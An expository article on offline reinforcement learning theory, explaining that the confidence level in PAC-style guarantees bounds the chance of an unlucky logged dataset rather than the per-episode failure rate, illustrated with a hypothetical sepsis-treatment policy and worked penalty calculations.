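# What the Confidence Level in Offline Reinforcement Learning Guarantees Measures: Unlucky Datasets, Not Failed Episodes

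## Learning a policy from logged episodes, and the form its guarantees take

Reinforcement learning is machine learning for sequences of decisions in which each decision affects the circumstances of the next. An algorithm learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that should collect as much reward as possible. Usually it learns by acting and observing the results. In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, it has only a fixed record of earlier decisions and their results. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists robotic manipulation, autonomous driving and healthcare among the fields where researchers have explored this approach.

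Theorems about offline methods tend to share one form: with probability at least 1−δ, the learned policy performs within ε of the best possible policy. Here δ is small, often 0.05 or 0.01, and 1−δ is the confidence level. An offline problem involves more than one random event, so what the confidence level measures depends on which event the probability refers to.

### A treatment policy for sepsis

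Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) puts the risk of death in hospital at roughly 10 to 30 percent, and above 40 percent in septic shock. Doctors adjust fluids and drugs in stages as the patient responds, so sepsis treatment is well suited to reinforcement learning. One system, the Artificial Intelligence Clinician, learned treatment strategies from intensive-care data. The review *Medical world models* (2026) cites it as an example of care modeled as a sequence of states, actions and rewards.

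In a simplified example, a hospital holds records of 2,000 sepsis patients, each covering two days in twelve four-hour steps. The *state* at each step is what the record shows about the patient at that moment, such as blood pressure and the fluids given so far. The *action* is the dose of fluid and medication for the next four hours. The *reward* is 1 if blood pressure stays in the target range during the step and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one patient's course through all twelve steps, and the *horizon*, H, is the number of steps, here 12. A *policy*, π, assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state at every step.

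Chen and colleagues set this up as a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. If a learner knew those probabilities, it could find the best policy by working backwards. At step 12 it would choose, for each state, the action with the highest immediate reward. At step 11 it would add to each action's reward the average value of the states that action leads to, choose the action with the highest total, and continue back to step 1. An offline learner has to estimate the probabilities, or the totals, from the records.

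The *return* of an episode is the sum of the rewards in it:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

In the example, the return is the number of steps, from 0 to 12, that the patient spent in the target range. Two patients under the same policy can have very different returns. The *value* of a policy, V(π), is the expected return, the average over all the patients who might arrive and all the ways they might respond. A policy with a value of 9 could give every patient nine steps in the target range, or it could give three-quarters of patients all twelve and the rest none.

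The literature doesn't always distinguish "return" from "value". Duan and Wainwright (2024), in *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?*, call the value the "expected return", which is clear enough, but Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, at one point write of computing "the policy's return" when they mean the expectation. Some papers, including theirs, let the process run without a fixed end and give later rewards less weight. The same distinction between one episode's total and the average total applies in that setting.

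If π* is the policy with the highest value, the *suboptimality gap* of another policy π is

V(π*) − V(π).

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, measure the gap for a given starting state, while Chen and colleagues average it over a distribution of starting states. In both cases, the gap is a difference between two averages. In the hospital, a gap of 0.5 means that patients under π spend, on average, half a step less in the target range than they would under the best policy.

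### Learning without trials

The 2,000 records make up the *logged dataset*, D. The rule the hospital's doctors used to choose treatments, which may never have been written down, is the *behaviour policy*. Theorists describe the data in slightly different ways. Chen and colleagues, for simplicity, treat D as a collection of independent steps, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. Jin and colleagues keep whole episodes and allow the doctors to choose actions in any way, even changing their habits as they learn from earlier patients. But they require the reward and the next state to follow the true probabilities of the process, given the recorded state and action.

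Hospital records can violate that requirement. A doctor may give a stronger drug to a patient who looks worse than the chart suggests, and the data will then associate the drug with bad outcomes it did not cause. *Medical world models* warns of this kind of confounding, from physician behaviour and from the selection of patients for treatments. The probability 1−δ does not account for it, because the theorem assumes the requirement holds.

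Even sound records can only partly show what would have happened had the doctors followed a new policy, which the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes as a "what if" question. Records contain outcomes only for the treatments doctors actually gave, as *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) notes, and whether a strategy helps depends on the whole course of treatment.

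Logged data can contain very little direct evidence about a new policy, as an example from Jiang and Xie shows. Suppose there are two possible actions at each step and the behaviour policy picks between them by coin toss. The chance that a recorded patient received exactly the twelve actions a new policy would have chosen is 1 in 2¹², or 1 in 4,096, so the expected number of such patients among 2,000 is less than one. Methods that estimate value state by state make much better use of the same data because they can combine steps from different patients, but they are still estimating the results of a course of treatment that perhaps no patient in the file received.

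Jiang and Xie point out that online algorithms experiment with whatever decisions they select, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be when the environment consists of patients. An offline learner can't experiment, so it can't discover its mistakes by trying its decisions and observing the results.

Chen and colleagues give a small case in which this matters. There are two treatments with average rewards of 1 and 0, and each recorded result carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The dataset holds N−1 results for the better treatment and a single result for the worse one. An algorithm that picks whichever treatment has the higher recorded average will pick the worse one with probability at least 0.075, however large N is. The reason is that the lone result for the worse treatment comes out at 1 or higher about 16 percent of the time, and further data on the other treatment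 do nothing to correct it. An online learner would give the worse treatment a few more times, watch its average fall, and switch. Offline, the lucky result stands. (The usual remedy, pessimism, subtracts a penalty from estimates that rest on few records.)

*Coverage* is the extent to which the dataset contains the states and actions that a policy would reach. Researchers commonly measure it by taking each pair of a state and an action, dividing how often the best policy would produce that pair by how often it appears in the data, and using the largest ratio. A ratio near 1 means that the doctors already acted much like the best policy, and an infinite ratio means that the best policy would produce a pair that the data could never contain.

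### Probably approximately correct

The pairing of ε with δ comes from the theory of learning from examples. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) asked when an algorithm can learn a rule for recognising something from examples drawn from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1−1/h, the algorithm had to produce a program that never wrongly answers yes and misses at most a share 1/h of the true cases. The adjustable number h sets both bounds, and Valiant remarked that using two parameters would be more precise.

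His illustration is an urn with a very large number of marbles of S different types. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, with probability above 1−1/h, to get a sample that includes the types of all but a fraction 1/h of the marbles. For h = 100 and ten types, that is about 2,900 draws. The 1 percent then has two meanings. One is the share of marbles whose type the sample may miss. The other is a limit on the share of samples that miss more than that: if many people each drew 2,900 marbles, fewer than one in a hundred of them would miss the types of more than 1 percent of the marbles.

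Kearns, Li and colleagues, in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, used separate letters, ε and δ, for the two quantities and explained them with an example about lions. An algorithm sees examples of lions and must learn a list of attributes that identifies them. Very small lions exist, but they are so rare that the sample may contain none, in which case "is large" stays on the list. The rule will then misjudge only those rare animals, and ε limits how much of this error is acceptable. The algorithm can also go wrong if, by bad luck, every lion in the sample walks on two legs. "Walks on two legs" then stays on the list, and the rule fails on a large part of all future lions. δ limits the probability of drawing a sample that misleading.

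The two are not equally expensive to reduce. The algorithm of Kearns and colleagues begins with every possible condition on the list and strikes out each one that some example violates. For n yes-or-no attributes it needs

(2n/ε) · (ln 2n + ln 1/δ)

examples. With ten attributes and both ε and δ at 0.05, that is about 2,400. Lowering δ to 0.005 raises the number to about 3,300. Lowering ε to 0.005 instead raises it to about 24,000. Confidence enters through a logarithm, so a tenfold improvement in δ costs this learner less than 40 percent more data, while a tenfold improvement in the error rate on new cases costs ten times as much.

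Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, credit the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC, to Dana Angluin, who used it in 1988 for Valiant's model. The idea had reached reinforcement learning by 1994, when Fiechter's *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* required a learner to produce, with probability at least 1−δ, a policy whose expected value from the initial state is within ε of the best policy's.

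Fiechter's requirement reads much like Valiant's, but ε has a different meaning. For Valiant and for Kearns and colleagues, ε is the probability that the learned rule errs on the next example. For Fiechter, it is the distance between two expected values, in units of reward. The reinforcement-learning version therefore drops the original bound on how often things go wrong in new cases, and δ is the only probability left.

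Strehl and colleagues gave the phrase another meaning. Their agent never stops learning, and they count the time steps at which its current policy has a value more than ε below the best. An algorithm qualifies if, with probability at least 1−δ, that count stays below a polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ. Later Uniform-PAC bounds control these counts for every ε at once. Strehl and colleagues describe ε as setting the quality of behaviour and δ as "a measure of confidence". They observe that Valiant's notion is more "off-line", because the learner makes all its mistakes in a learning phase before it settles on an answer.

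Offline reinforcement learning restores that order of events. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, defines an (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm as one that, with probability at least 1−δ, outputs a policy whose value is within ε of optimal after a specified number of episodes. One of his motivating cases is a policy learned from hospital records, which he argues nobody should deploy without a certificate, "with quantified confidence", that it improves on current practice. Chen and colleagues state the offline goal in the same way. Writing π̂ for the learned policy, they ask for

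V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ ε

with high probability, from as few records as possible.

### The dataset first, then the patients

In the hospital, chance affects first the dataset and later each new patient's episode. Which 2,000 people fell ill, which doctor was on duty and how each patient responded were all partly luck, so another two years of admissions would have produced a different dataset. The algorithm turns this dataset into a policy, π̂, which is then fixed. When new patients arrive, chance determines each one's starting state and response at every step, and therefore the return of that episode.

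The logged data is drawn once, while a new outcome is drawn for each later patient. An unlucky dataset can therefore affect all of those patients. If the file contains the one result that makes the worse treatment look better, they all get the worse treatment, and their outcomes don't change the policy. An unlucky outcome affects only that patient and can happen under any policy, including the best.

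More data help only with the first kind of luck. Duan and Wainwright report that the gap for standard offline methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a dataset of size n, so reaching a gap of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 samples. They prove that under certain stability conditions the gap shrinks like 1/n, so about 100 samples are enough. Both rates describe how fast V(π̂) approaches V(π*). With unlimited data and good coverage, the learner would arrive at π*, but patients treated under π* would still differ in their returns, and some would presumably still die.

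A separate quantity, the *per-episode failure probability* p, describes the risk to those patients. It is the chance that a single episode under the fixed policy π̂ ends in a chosen bad outcome, such as death within the two days or fewer than four steps in the target range. p depends on the dataset, because the dataset determined π̂, but it is a probability over new patients.

Suppose the hospital receives a policy with a guarantee that, with probability at least 95 percent, its value is within ε of the best. The remaining 5 percent, δ, is a probability over datasets. Of every hundred datasets the hospital could have collected, at most about five would have led the algorithm to a policy with a gap above ε. This does not mean that at most about five of every hundred patients treated under the policy will come to harm.

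## Where the probability enters a pessimistic offline bound

The 5 percent enters the proof of such a guarantee at one point. The pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues is a convenient example because its proof is short and many later proofs follow its outline. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, as a planner with full knowledge would, but it estimates everything from the records and subtracts a penalty from each estimate.

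### The algorithm

When the algorithm reaches step h, it already has an estimated value V̂ₕ₊₁(s) for every state at the following step. (After the last step, that value is zero.) It then does four things:

1. For each state s and action a, it estimates the *Bellman backup*, which is the average reward now plus the average of V̂ₕ₊₁ over the states that may come next. Bₕ(s,a) stands for the true backup and B̂ₕ(s,a) for the estimate from the dataset.
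2. It subtracts a penalty, Γₕ(s,a), which is larger where the records are fewer.
3. It truncates the result to lie between 0 and H−h+1, the least and the most reward that the remaining steps can bring. The outcome is a score, Q̂ₕ(s,a).
4. In each state it chooses the action with the highest score. That choice is the learned policy π̂ at step h, and the winning score becomes V̂ₕ(s).

Suppose that, for one state at the twelfth and last step, the hospital's file holds 400 patients who received a low dose and four who received a high dose. Of the 400, 280 stayed in the target range, and so did all of the four. The raw averages are 0.70 and 1.00. For a one-step choice like this, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use the penalty

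√( log(2A/δ) / 2N ),

where A is the number of actions and N the number of records for the action in question. With two actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.07 for the low dose and 0.74 for the high dose. The scores are then 0.63 and 0.26, so the algorithm picks the low dose and carries 0.63 back to step 11 as the value of that state.

### The good event

The penalty does its job if it is at least as large as the error in the estimate. Jin and colleagues write ξ for δ, and they call Γ a *ξ-uncertainty quantifier* if the event

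|B̂ₕ(s,a) − Bₕ(s,a)| ≤ Γₕ(s,a) for every state, action and step

has probability at least 1−ξ under P_D, the distribution of the data-collecting process. The *good event* is therefore a set of datasets. The hospital's file either belongs to it or does not, and the hospital cannot tell which, because it does not know the true backups. The definition does not involve any future patient.

In the two-dose example, δ enters through Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded results is likely to stray from its expectation. It implies that each of the two recorded averages differs from its expectation by more than its penalty with probability at most δ/2, so the chance that either does is at most δ.

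With several steps, the usual inequalities don't apply directly to V̂ₕ₊₁, because they require a function chosen without looking at the data, and V̂ₕ₊₁ comes from the same file that the algorithm uses to estimate its average. Jin and colleagues solve this for *linear* problems, in which average rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of the state and action. They take a finite set of functions, dense enough that one of them lies close to any V̂ₕ₊₁ the algorithm could produce, and prove an inequality for each function at each step. Each inequality fails with probability at most ξ divided by the product of H and the size of the set, so the probability that any of them fails is at most ξ. All of these probabilities are under P_D.

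### The proof, line by line

On the good event, Jin and colleagues prove, the learned policy satisfies

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 · Σₕ E_π*[Γₕ(sₕ,aₕ)]

for every starting state. The right-hand side is twice the total penalty along an episode of the best policy, averaged over such episodes. A treatment with few records does not loosen the bound if the best policy never uses it.

The proof follows the error ιₕ(s,a) = Bₕ(s,a) − Q̂ₕ(s,a), the amount by which the algorithm's score falls short of the true backup. Its first line is an identity:

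V(π*) − V(π̂) = −Σₕ E_π̂[ιₕ] + Σₕ E_π*[ιₕ] + Σₕ E_π*[Q̂ₕ(sₕ,π*) − Q̂ₕ(sₕ,π̂)].

This holds for every dataset. Before the hospital collects its data, every quantity written with a hat is random, including the policy. Once the dataset is fixed, the scores, errors and policy are fixed functions, and only the course of a new episode is random. E_π̂ averages over episodes under the learned policy, and E_π* averages over episodes under the best policy.

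The second line deals with the last sum. In every state π̂ takes the action with the highest score, so π*'s action cannot score higher, and the sum is at most zero. This also holds for every dataset.

The third line is the only one that needs the good event. On it,

0 ≤ ιₕ(s,a) ≤ 2Γₕ(s,a)

for every state, action and step. Without truncation, the score is B̂ₕ − Γₕ, so the error is (Bₕ − B̂ₕ) + Γₕ. The difference in brackets lies between −Γₕ and Γₕ on the good event, which puts the error between 0 and 2Γₕ. Truncation does not upset this. Raising a negative score to zero cannot lift it above the true backup, which is never negative, and on the good event no score reaches the upper limit without the true backup reaching it too. The randomness in this line is entirely that of the dataset: with probability at least 1−ξ, the hospital has drawn a file for which the inequalities hold.

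The fourth line combines these results. The first sum is at most zero because it has a minus sign in front of errors that are at least zero. The second sum is at most 2 · Σₕ E_π*[Γₕ], which is the theorem's bound. Jin and colleagues specify that this expectation is over the episodes of π* "given the fixed function" Γₕ.

Without a penalty, the first sum would be hard to control, because the algorithm tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated, like the treatment with the one lucky result. Jin and colleagues call this *spurious correlation*. The second sum is easier to control because π* does not depend on the data.

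The proof does not use ξ after the third line. The remaining terms are expectations over episodes, which average good outcomes with bad ones, and no step limits how often episodes go badly.

ξ is not the probability of getting a poor policy either. The penalties depend on the dataset, so the bound does too. If the file has few records of the treatments that the best policy would use, the penalties on them are large, and the theorem allows a large gap even on the good event. Outside the good event, the algorithm may still happen to find an excellent policy. ξ limits only the probability of drawing a dataset for which the stated inequality is false.

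### A lower bound for every starting state

Jin and colleagues obtain their identity by comparing both policies with the algorithm's own estimate, V̂₁. The part that concerns the learned policy is useful by itself. If V_π̂(s) is the value of the learned policy for an episode that starts in state s, then

V̂₁(s) − V_π̂(s) = −Σₕ E_π̂[ιₕ | s₁ = s].

On the good event the errors are at least zero, so the pessimistic estimate V̂₁(s) is a lower bound on V_π̂(s), the learned policy's average return from s.

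The hospital can read this bound straight from the algorithm's output. It cannot do that with the bound on the gap, which averages the penalties over the episodes of a best policy that nobody knows. (Policy certificates in online learning are also bounds on the value or gap, announced before each episode.)

One good event covers every starting state. If the hospital lists V̂₁(s) for 500 possible conditions on admission, then with probability at least 95 percent over datasets, all 500 figures are at or below the true values. The hospital doesn't need to divide the 5 percent among them. A figure of 7 means that patients admitted in that condition would average at least seven steps in the target range, though some of them might have none.

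### The price of confidence

For linear problems, Jin and colleagues use the penalty

Γₕ(s,a) = β · √( φᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ ), with β = c · d · H · √log(2dHK/ξ).

φ is the list of features of s and a, Λₕ is a matrix that summarises the features in the records for step h, K is the number of recorded episodes and c is a constant. The first square root shrinks as records resembling s and a accumulate. If every pair of a state and an action has a feature of its own, it is roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of records of that pair.

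The confidence parameter appears only inside the logarithm, and the logarithm is itself under a square root. With d = 10, H = 20 and K = 10,000, the penalty changes as follows:

| ξ | log(2dHK/ξ) | Penalty relative to ξ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 19.8 | 1.04 |
| 0.001 | 22.1 | 1.10 |
| 0.000001 | 29.0 | 1.26 |

Lowering the allowed rate of bad datasets from one in twenty to one in a million widens the penalty by 26 percent. When the data cover the best policy well, the bound on the gap shrinks like 1/√K, so about 60 percent more episodes would restore it to its former size. Steier finds that across the literature the required sample size is generally proportional to log(1/δ)/ε², so greater accuracy again requires much more data than greater confidence.

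The penalties grow by a larger proportion in smaller problems, because the other factors inside the logarithm are smaller. In the two-dose example, the same change in δ from 0.05 to one in a million widens the penalties by 86 percent. The low dose then scores 0.56 and the high dose falls below zero, so the algorithm still picks the low dose. The allowed chance of a misleading file is now 50,000 times smaller, but the patients get the same treatment, with the same chance of a bad outcome.

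Raising the confidence level enlarges the bound by only a small proportion, but the bound can already be very large. The proof for linear problems requires that 36 + 8 log(64c²) ≤ c²/4, so c must be at least about 22. In the example with 10,000 episodes, β is then about 18,600. Even if every recorded step had the same features as the one in question, with φ of length 1, the square root would be about 1/100 and the penalty about 186. No episode in that problem can return more than 20, so truncation would set every score to zero, and the guarantee would hold but be uninformative.

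Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, obtain a smaller bound for problems with finitely many states and actions. It improves on a direct application of the linear result by a factor of SA, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The confidence parameter δ is still inside a logarithm, log(HSA/δ). Better analysis like this makes the bound more useful at a given sample size without changing what δ means.

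### Averaging over datasets

Some theorems have no confidence level because they average over datasets as well. Rashidinejad and colleagues state the goal of offline learning as a small value of

E_D[ V(π*) − V(π̂) ],

the expected gap over all the datasets the process could have produced.

A bound that holds with high probability gives one on this average. Suppose that the gap is at most b with probability at least 1−δ, where b is a fixed number, and that each reward lies between 0 and 1. On the good datasets the gap is at most b. On the others, which have total probability at most δ, it can't exceed H, the largest possible return. Therefore

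E_D[ V(π*) − V(π̂) ] ≤ b + δH.

In the hospital, where H is 12, δ = 0.05 adds 0.6 of a step to the bound on the average gap, and δ = 0.0005 adds 0.006.

The simple form of this argument needs a b that is the same for every dataset. The general bound of Jin and colleagues varies with the dataset because its penalties do, so the argument has to use the bound's average over datasets in place of b. They also give fixed bounds for data that cover the best policy well enough or explore all the features. Yin and Wang's bound is fixed too, because it depends on how often the behaviour policy tends to take each action in each state, not on the particular dataset collected.

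Making δ smaller raises b slightly and lowers δH, so there is a best compromise. Rashidinejad and colleagues set δ = 1/N, where N is now the total number of records. For a one-step choice with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1−2δ the gap is at most

2 · √( C · log(2A/δ) / N ),

provided N is large enough. Here C is at least 1 divided by the probability that a record concerns the best action. With two actions, half the records expected to concern the best one, and N = 10,000, a δ of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.059. The bad datasets add up to 2δ = 0.1, for a total of about 0.16. With δ = 1/N the bound rises to 0.092, but the bad datasets add only 0.0002. The average gap is therefore at most about 0.092, and the smaller δ gives the better result.

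Averaging turns δ into a small amount of lost reward. The result is an expectation over both datasets and patients, and it does not limit how often either turns out badly. It also describes the hospital's position less well, because the hospital has only one dataset.

Converting a bound on the average gap into one that holds at a given confidence level makes it much looser. If the expected gap is at most b, Markov's inequality implies only that the gap exceeds b/δ with probability at most δ. At 95 percent confidence, this multiplies the bound by 20, whereas the bound from the direct proof depends on δ only through a logarithm. Rashidinejad and colleagues accordingly describe their high-probability bound as the stronger result.

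### Theorems from 2026

Recent work has extended these guarantees to new kinds of data and new objectives, and the probability still enters through a good event. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) uses a pessimistic algorithm with log(1/δ) in its penalty and bounds the gap with probability at least 1−2δ. The proofs in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) assume that two good events both hold, one for the estimated rewards and one for the offline learner, and also give a bound with probability at least 1−2δ. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) deals with hidden causes that can distort data such as hospital records, and its proof splits the gap into separate terms and bounds them on a good event.

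A change of objective does not alter the meaning of δ either. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, replace the expected return with a measure that can penalise variability. For a random quantity X, the measure is

−(1/β) · log E[e^(−βX)],

and they apply it afresh at every step. (This β is unrelated to the one in the penalty above.) With β above zero, an uncertain prospect counts for less than its average, so a policy with erratic results scores worse than a steady one with the same mean.

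As before, the proof combines two events, each with probability at least 1−δ. In the first, the algorithm's estimate is a lower bound on the learned policy's risk-adjusted value from every state. In the second, the file contains enough records of what the best policy would do. Together they give a guarantee with probability at least 1−2δ. β represents the policy's attitude to risk, while δ still refers to the dataset. Increasing caution about outcomes also requires far more data than increasing confidence. Bahrami and colleagues prove that in the worst case the required number of samples grows exponentially with the size of β times the effective length of the process.

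Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study files that record only one result per episode, such as whether the patient recovered, instead of a reward at every step. In their basic setting, the label for an episode equals its return on average. Their algorithm estimates the missing rewards by finding per-step values whose sums fit the labels, and then learns pessimistically. With probability at least 1−δ, the gap is at most of order

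H² · √(C/n),

where n is the number of episodes and C measures how well the data cover the best policy. (The formula leaves out logarithmic factors, including the one that contains δ, and terms for imperfect models and a limited number of iterations.) They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an expected gap of a smaller order in H or n. The upper bound is therefore a statement about most datasets, and the lower bound one about their average.

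The gap in their theorem is again a difference between expected returns, but here the expectation also averages over a random choice of policy. The algorithm produces a collection of policies, and at the start of each episode it draws one at random and follows it to the end. Some policies in the collection may therefore have a larger gap than the bound.

Ren and Xie also consider an objective in which each step either succeeds or fails, and an episode counts as 1 only if every step succeeds. The value of a policy is then the probability that a whole episode succeeds, so a gap of at most ε means that the learned policy's probability of failure is at most ε higher than the best policy's. The bound on the gap, ε, therefore limits failures in single episodes, while δ is still the probability of a misleading dataset. Ren and Xie prove that if the dataset records only whether the whole episode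 succeeded, any offline learner may need a number of episodes proportional to 2^H, even with good coverage and deterministic transitions, so each additional step can double the amount of data required.

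## The two probabilities computed in small examples

In a problem with one decision and two treatments, the penalty that δ produces and the per-episode failure probability p are both easy to calculate.

### A treatment that fails one patient in five

A hospital has a standard treatment that always gives a reward of 0.5. A new treatment gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and a reward of 0 counts as a failure. The hospital knows how the standard treatment performs, but it has to estimate how the new one performs from 1,000 logged uses, 800 of which succeeded. Each episode consists of one patient and one choice of treatment.

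A pessimistic learner picks the new treatment if its score, the recorded average of 0.8 minus the penalty, is above 0.5. As in the two-dose example, the penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

√( log(1/δ) / 2N ).

The factor 2A that Rashidinejad and colleagues include is unnecessary here, because only one average is uncertain and only an overestimate can make the score too high.

For δ = 0.001, the penalty is about 0.059 and the new treatment's score is 0.741. The learner picks the new treatment, which is the best policy, so the suboptimality gap is zero. It would have kept the standard treatment only if fewer than 559 of the new treatment's 1,000 logged uses had succeeded, which has probability below 10⁻⁵⁰. The new treatment still fails for each patient with probability 0.2, which is 200 times δ.

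At δ = 0.000001, the penalty rises to 0.083 and the score falls to 0.717. The learner still makes the same choice and a fifth of patients still fail, so the failure rate is now 200,000 times δ.

The guarantee does limit the failure rate in this example, because a reward of 1 or 0 makes the value of the new treatment equal to its success rate. A score of 0.741 is a lower bound on that success rate, so the hospital can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that the treatment will fail for at most 25.9 percent of patients. The limit on the failure rate is therefore 0.259, not the δ of 0.001. Lowering δ to one in a million increases the hospital's confidence but raises this limit to 0.283.

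With less data, δ can affect which treatment the learner picks. Suppose the file holds only 50 uses of the new treatment, 40 of them successful:

| δ | Penalty | Score | Choice | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.173 | 0.627 | New | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.263 | 0.537 | New | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.372 | 0.428 | Standard | 0 |

At the smallest δ, the failures stop only because the standard treatment never fails. If it instead gave 1 or 0 with equal probability, its value would still be 0.5 and the learner would make the same three choices. The switch in the last row would then raise the failure probability from 0.2 to 0.5. A stricter confidence level favours the option whose average is less uncertain, and that option can be more dangerous for patients.

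### Failures that share a dataset

With 1,000 logged uses, practically every file leads to the same treatment, so the failures all come from the luck of individual patients. At the other extreme, they could all come from the file. Suppose that with probability 0.01 the dataset misleads the learner into a policy that fails every patient, and that otherwise the policy fails nobody. Before the hospital collects its data, each future patient has a 1 percent chance of failure. A policy that fails patients independently, each with probability 0.01, gives them the same chance. Over 1,000 patients, however, the two cases look very different:

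| | All failures come from the dataset | Failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no failures | 0.99 | 0.00004 |
| Standard deviation of the number | 99.5 | 3.1 |
| Chance that the second patient fails if the first did | 1 | 0.01 |

When all failures come from the dataset, each hospital has either 0 or 1,000 failures, and the expected number, 10, is a weighted average of the two. When failures are independent, most hospitals have about 10 and almost none has 0.

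The failures occur together because every patient receives the same policy. Once the file is fixed, one patient's outcome has no effect on another's. But someone who doesn't know whether the file is misleading can learn that from the first patient's outcome and use it to predict the second's.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) makes the same distinction with coins. One forecaster expects independent tosses, each with a one-third chance of tails. Another believes there is a one-third chance that the coin always lands tails, and that otherwise it always lands heads. They give identical forecasts for any single toss, so those forecasts cannot show which forecaster is right. For ten tails in a row, however, the first forecaster's probability is 1 in 59,049, while the second's is still 1 in 3.

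More patients don't average out the effect of a bad file. If p(D) is the failure probability under the policy learned from dataset D, the share of failures among m patients has variance

Var(p(D)) + E[ p(D)(1 − p(D)) ] / m.

The first term comes from differences between datasets and does not depend on m, while the second comes from the luck of individual patients and shrinks as m grows. With independent failures at a fixed rate of 0.01, the first term is zero and the second is 0.0099/m. After a million patients, the share of failures would typically be within a few hundredths of a percentage point of 1 percent. When all failures come from the dataset, the first term is 0.0099 and the second is zero. The share is then either 0 or 100 percent, even after a million patients.

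This risk would average out only across independent datasets. If 100 hospitals each learned a policy from their own independent records, on average one would get a harmful policy. If all 100 used the same policy learned from a single dataset, there would be a 99 percent chance that none had a harmful policy and a 1 percent chance that all did.

Shared policies are common in practice. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) write in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that most real-world reinforcement-learning agents have to run on many independent devices, and that their makers cannot patch them quickly. They also note that assessing an outcome can take several years in crop management and clinical tests. In the extreme example above, the first failure would reveal that the policy was bad, but a hospital that waited years for results would by then have treated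 many other patients with it.

### The chance of failure over both draws

Most policies are subject to both kinds of luck. Suppose the learned policy's failure probability is at most α whenever the dataset belongs to the good event, which has probability at least 1−δ. This *failure ceiling*, α, is an upper limit, and the true rate may be lower. Outside the good event nothing limits the failure probability except that it can't exceed 1. If b is the probability of a dataset outside the good event, then b ≤ δ, and the chance that a new patient fails, averaged over datasets as well, is

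E[p(D)] ≤ (1 − b)α + b = α + b(1 − α) ≤ α + δ − αδ.

For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.145. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, derives the same formula from the chance of success, which is at least (1−α)(1−δ), here 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. (He writes ε for α, and a success in his setting is a prediction set that contains the true answer for a new case.)

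The 0.145 figure is a *marginal guarantee*, which averages over both the dataset and the new episode. It would limit the long-run share of failures if every patient received a policy learned from a fresh dataset. A hospital with only one dataset can be 95 percent confident that its policy will fail for at most 10 percent of patients, but if the dataset is a bad one, the bound allows the policy to fail for all of them. Tolerance guarantees therefore state α and δ separately.

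The bound is exact only if every good dataset gives a failure probability of exactly α and the bad datasets, which have total probability δ, always lead to failure. A bad dataset often produces a policy that fails only some of the time. If policies from bad datasets failed for at most 30 percent of patients, the combined chance of failure would be at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.11.

Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 reduces the original bound from 0.145 to about 0.101. Lowering δ further cannot bring the bound below 0.1; for that, the hospital would need a policy with a lower failure ceiling.

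δ by itself limits the chance of failure when α = 0, meaning that the policy cannot fail on a good dataset. The policy whose failures all come from the dataset is one such case. A more realistic one is a robot that always starts in the same cell of a maze, where each move has a certain result and the learned policy involves no chance. It receives 1 if it reaches the exit within the horizon and 0 otherwise. Every episode is then identical, so the return always equals the value. If the exit is reachable in time, the best value is 1, and a policy with a gap below 1 must also have a value of 1. A guarantee of such a gap with probability 1−δ therefore means that, with at least that probability, the robot never fails at all.

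### Redrawing the dataset 100,000 times

In a simulation, researchers can collect the dataset again and again and observe how much the learned policy depends on it. Work on *safe policy improvement* often does this. The aim is to use records from an existing baseline policy to find a new one that is at least nearly as good. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) gives the condition as

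Pr( V(π_new) ≥ V(π_baseline) − ζ ) > 1 − δ,

where ζ is the permitted loss. "Safe" here means that the new policy's expected return is not much lower than the baseline's. An improvement in this sense can still increase the number of failures, as the new treatment does when it replaces a standard treatment that never fails.

Laroche and colleagues propose SPIBB, an algorithm that copies the baseline's probability for every state-action pair with too few records. In each state, it gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records. In their illustration, the baseline chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the estimated values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first and fourth actions have too few records, so SPIBB leaves them at 0.1 and 0.2, even though the fourth has the highest estimate, and gives the other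 0.7 to the third. A looser variant can also reduce the probability of a rarely recorded action, so it drops the first action and gives the third 0.8.

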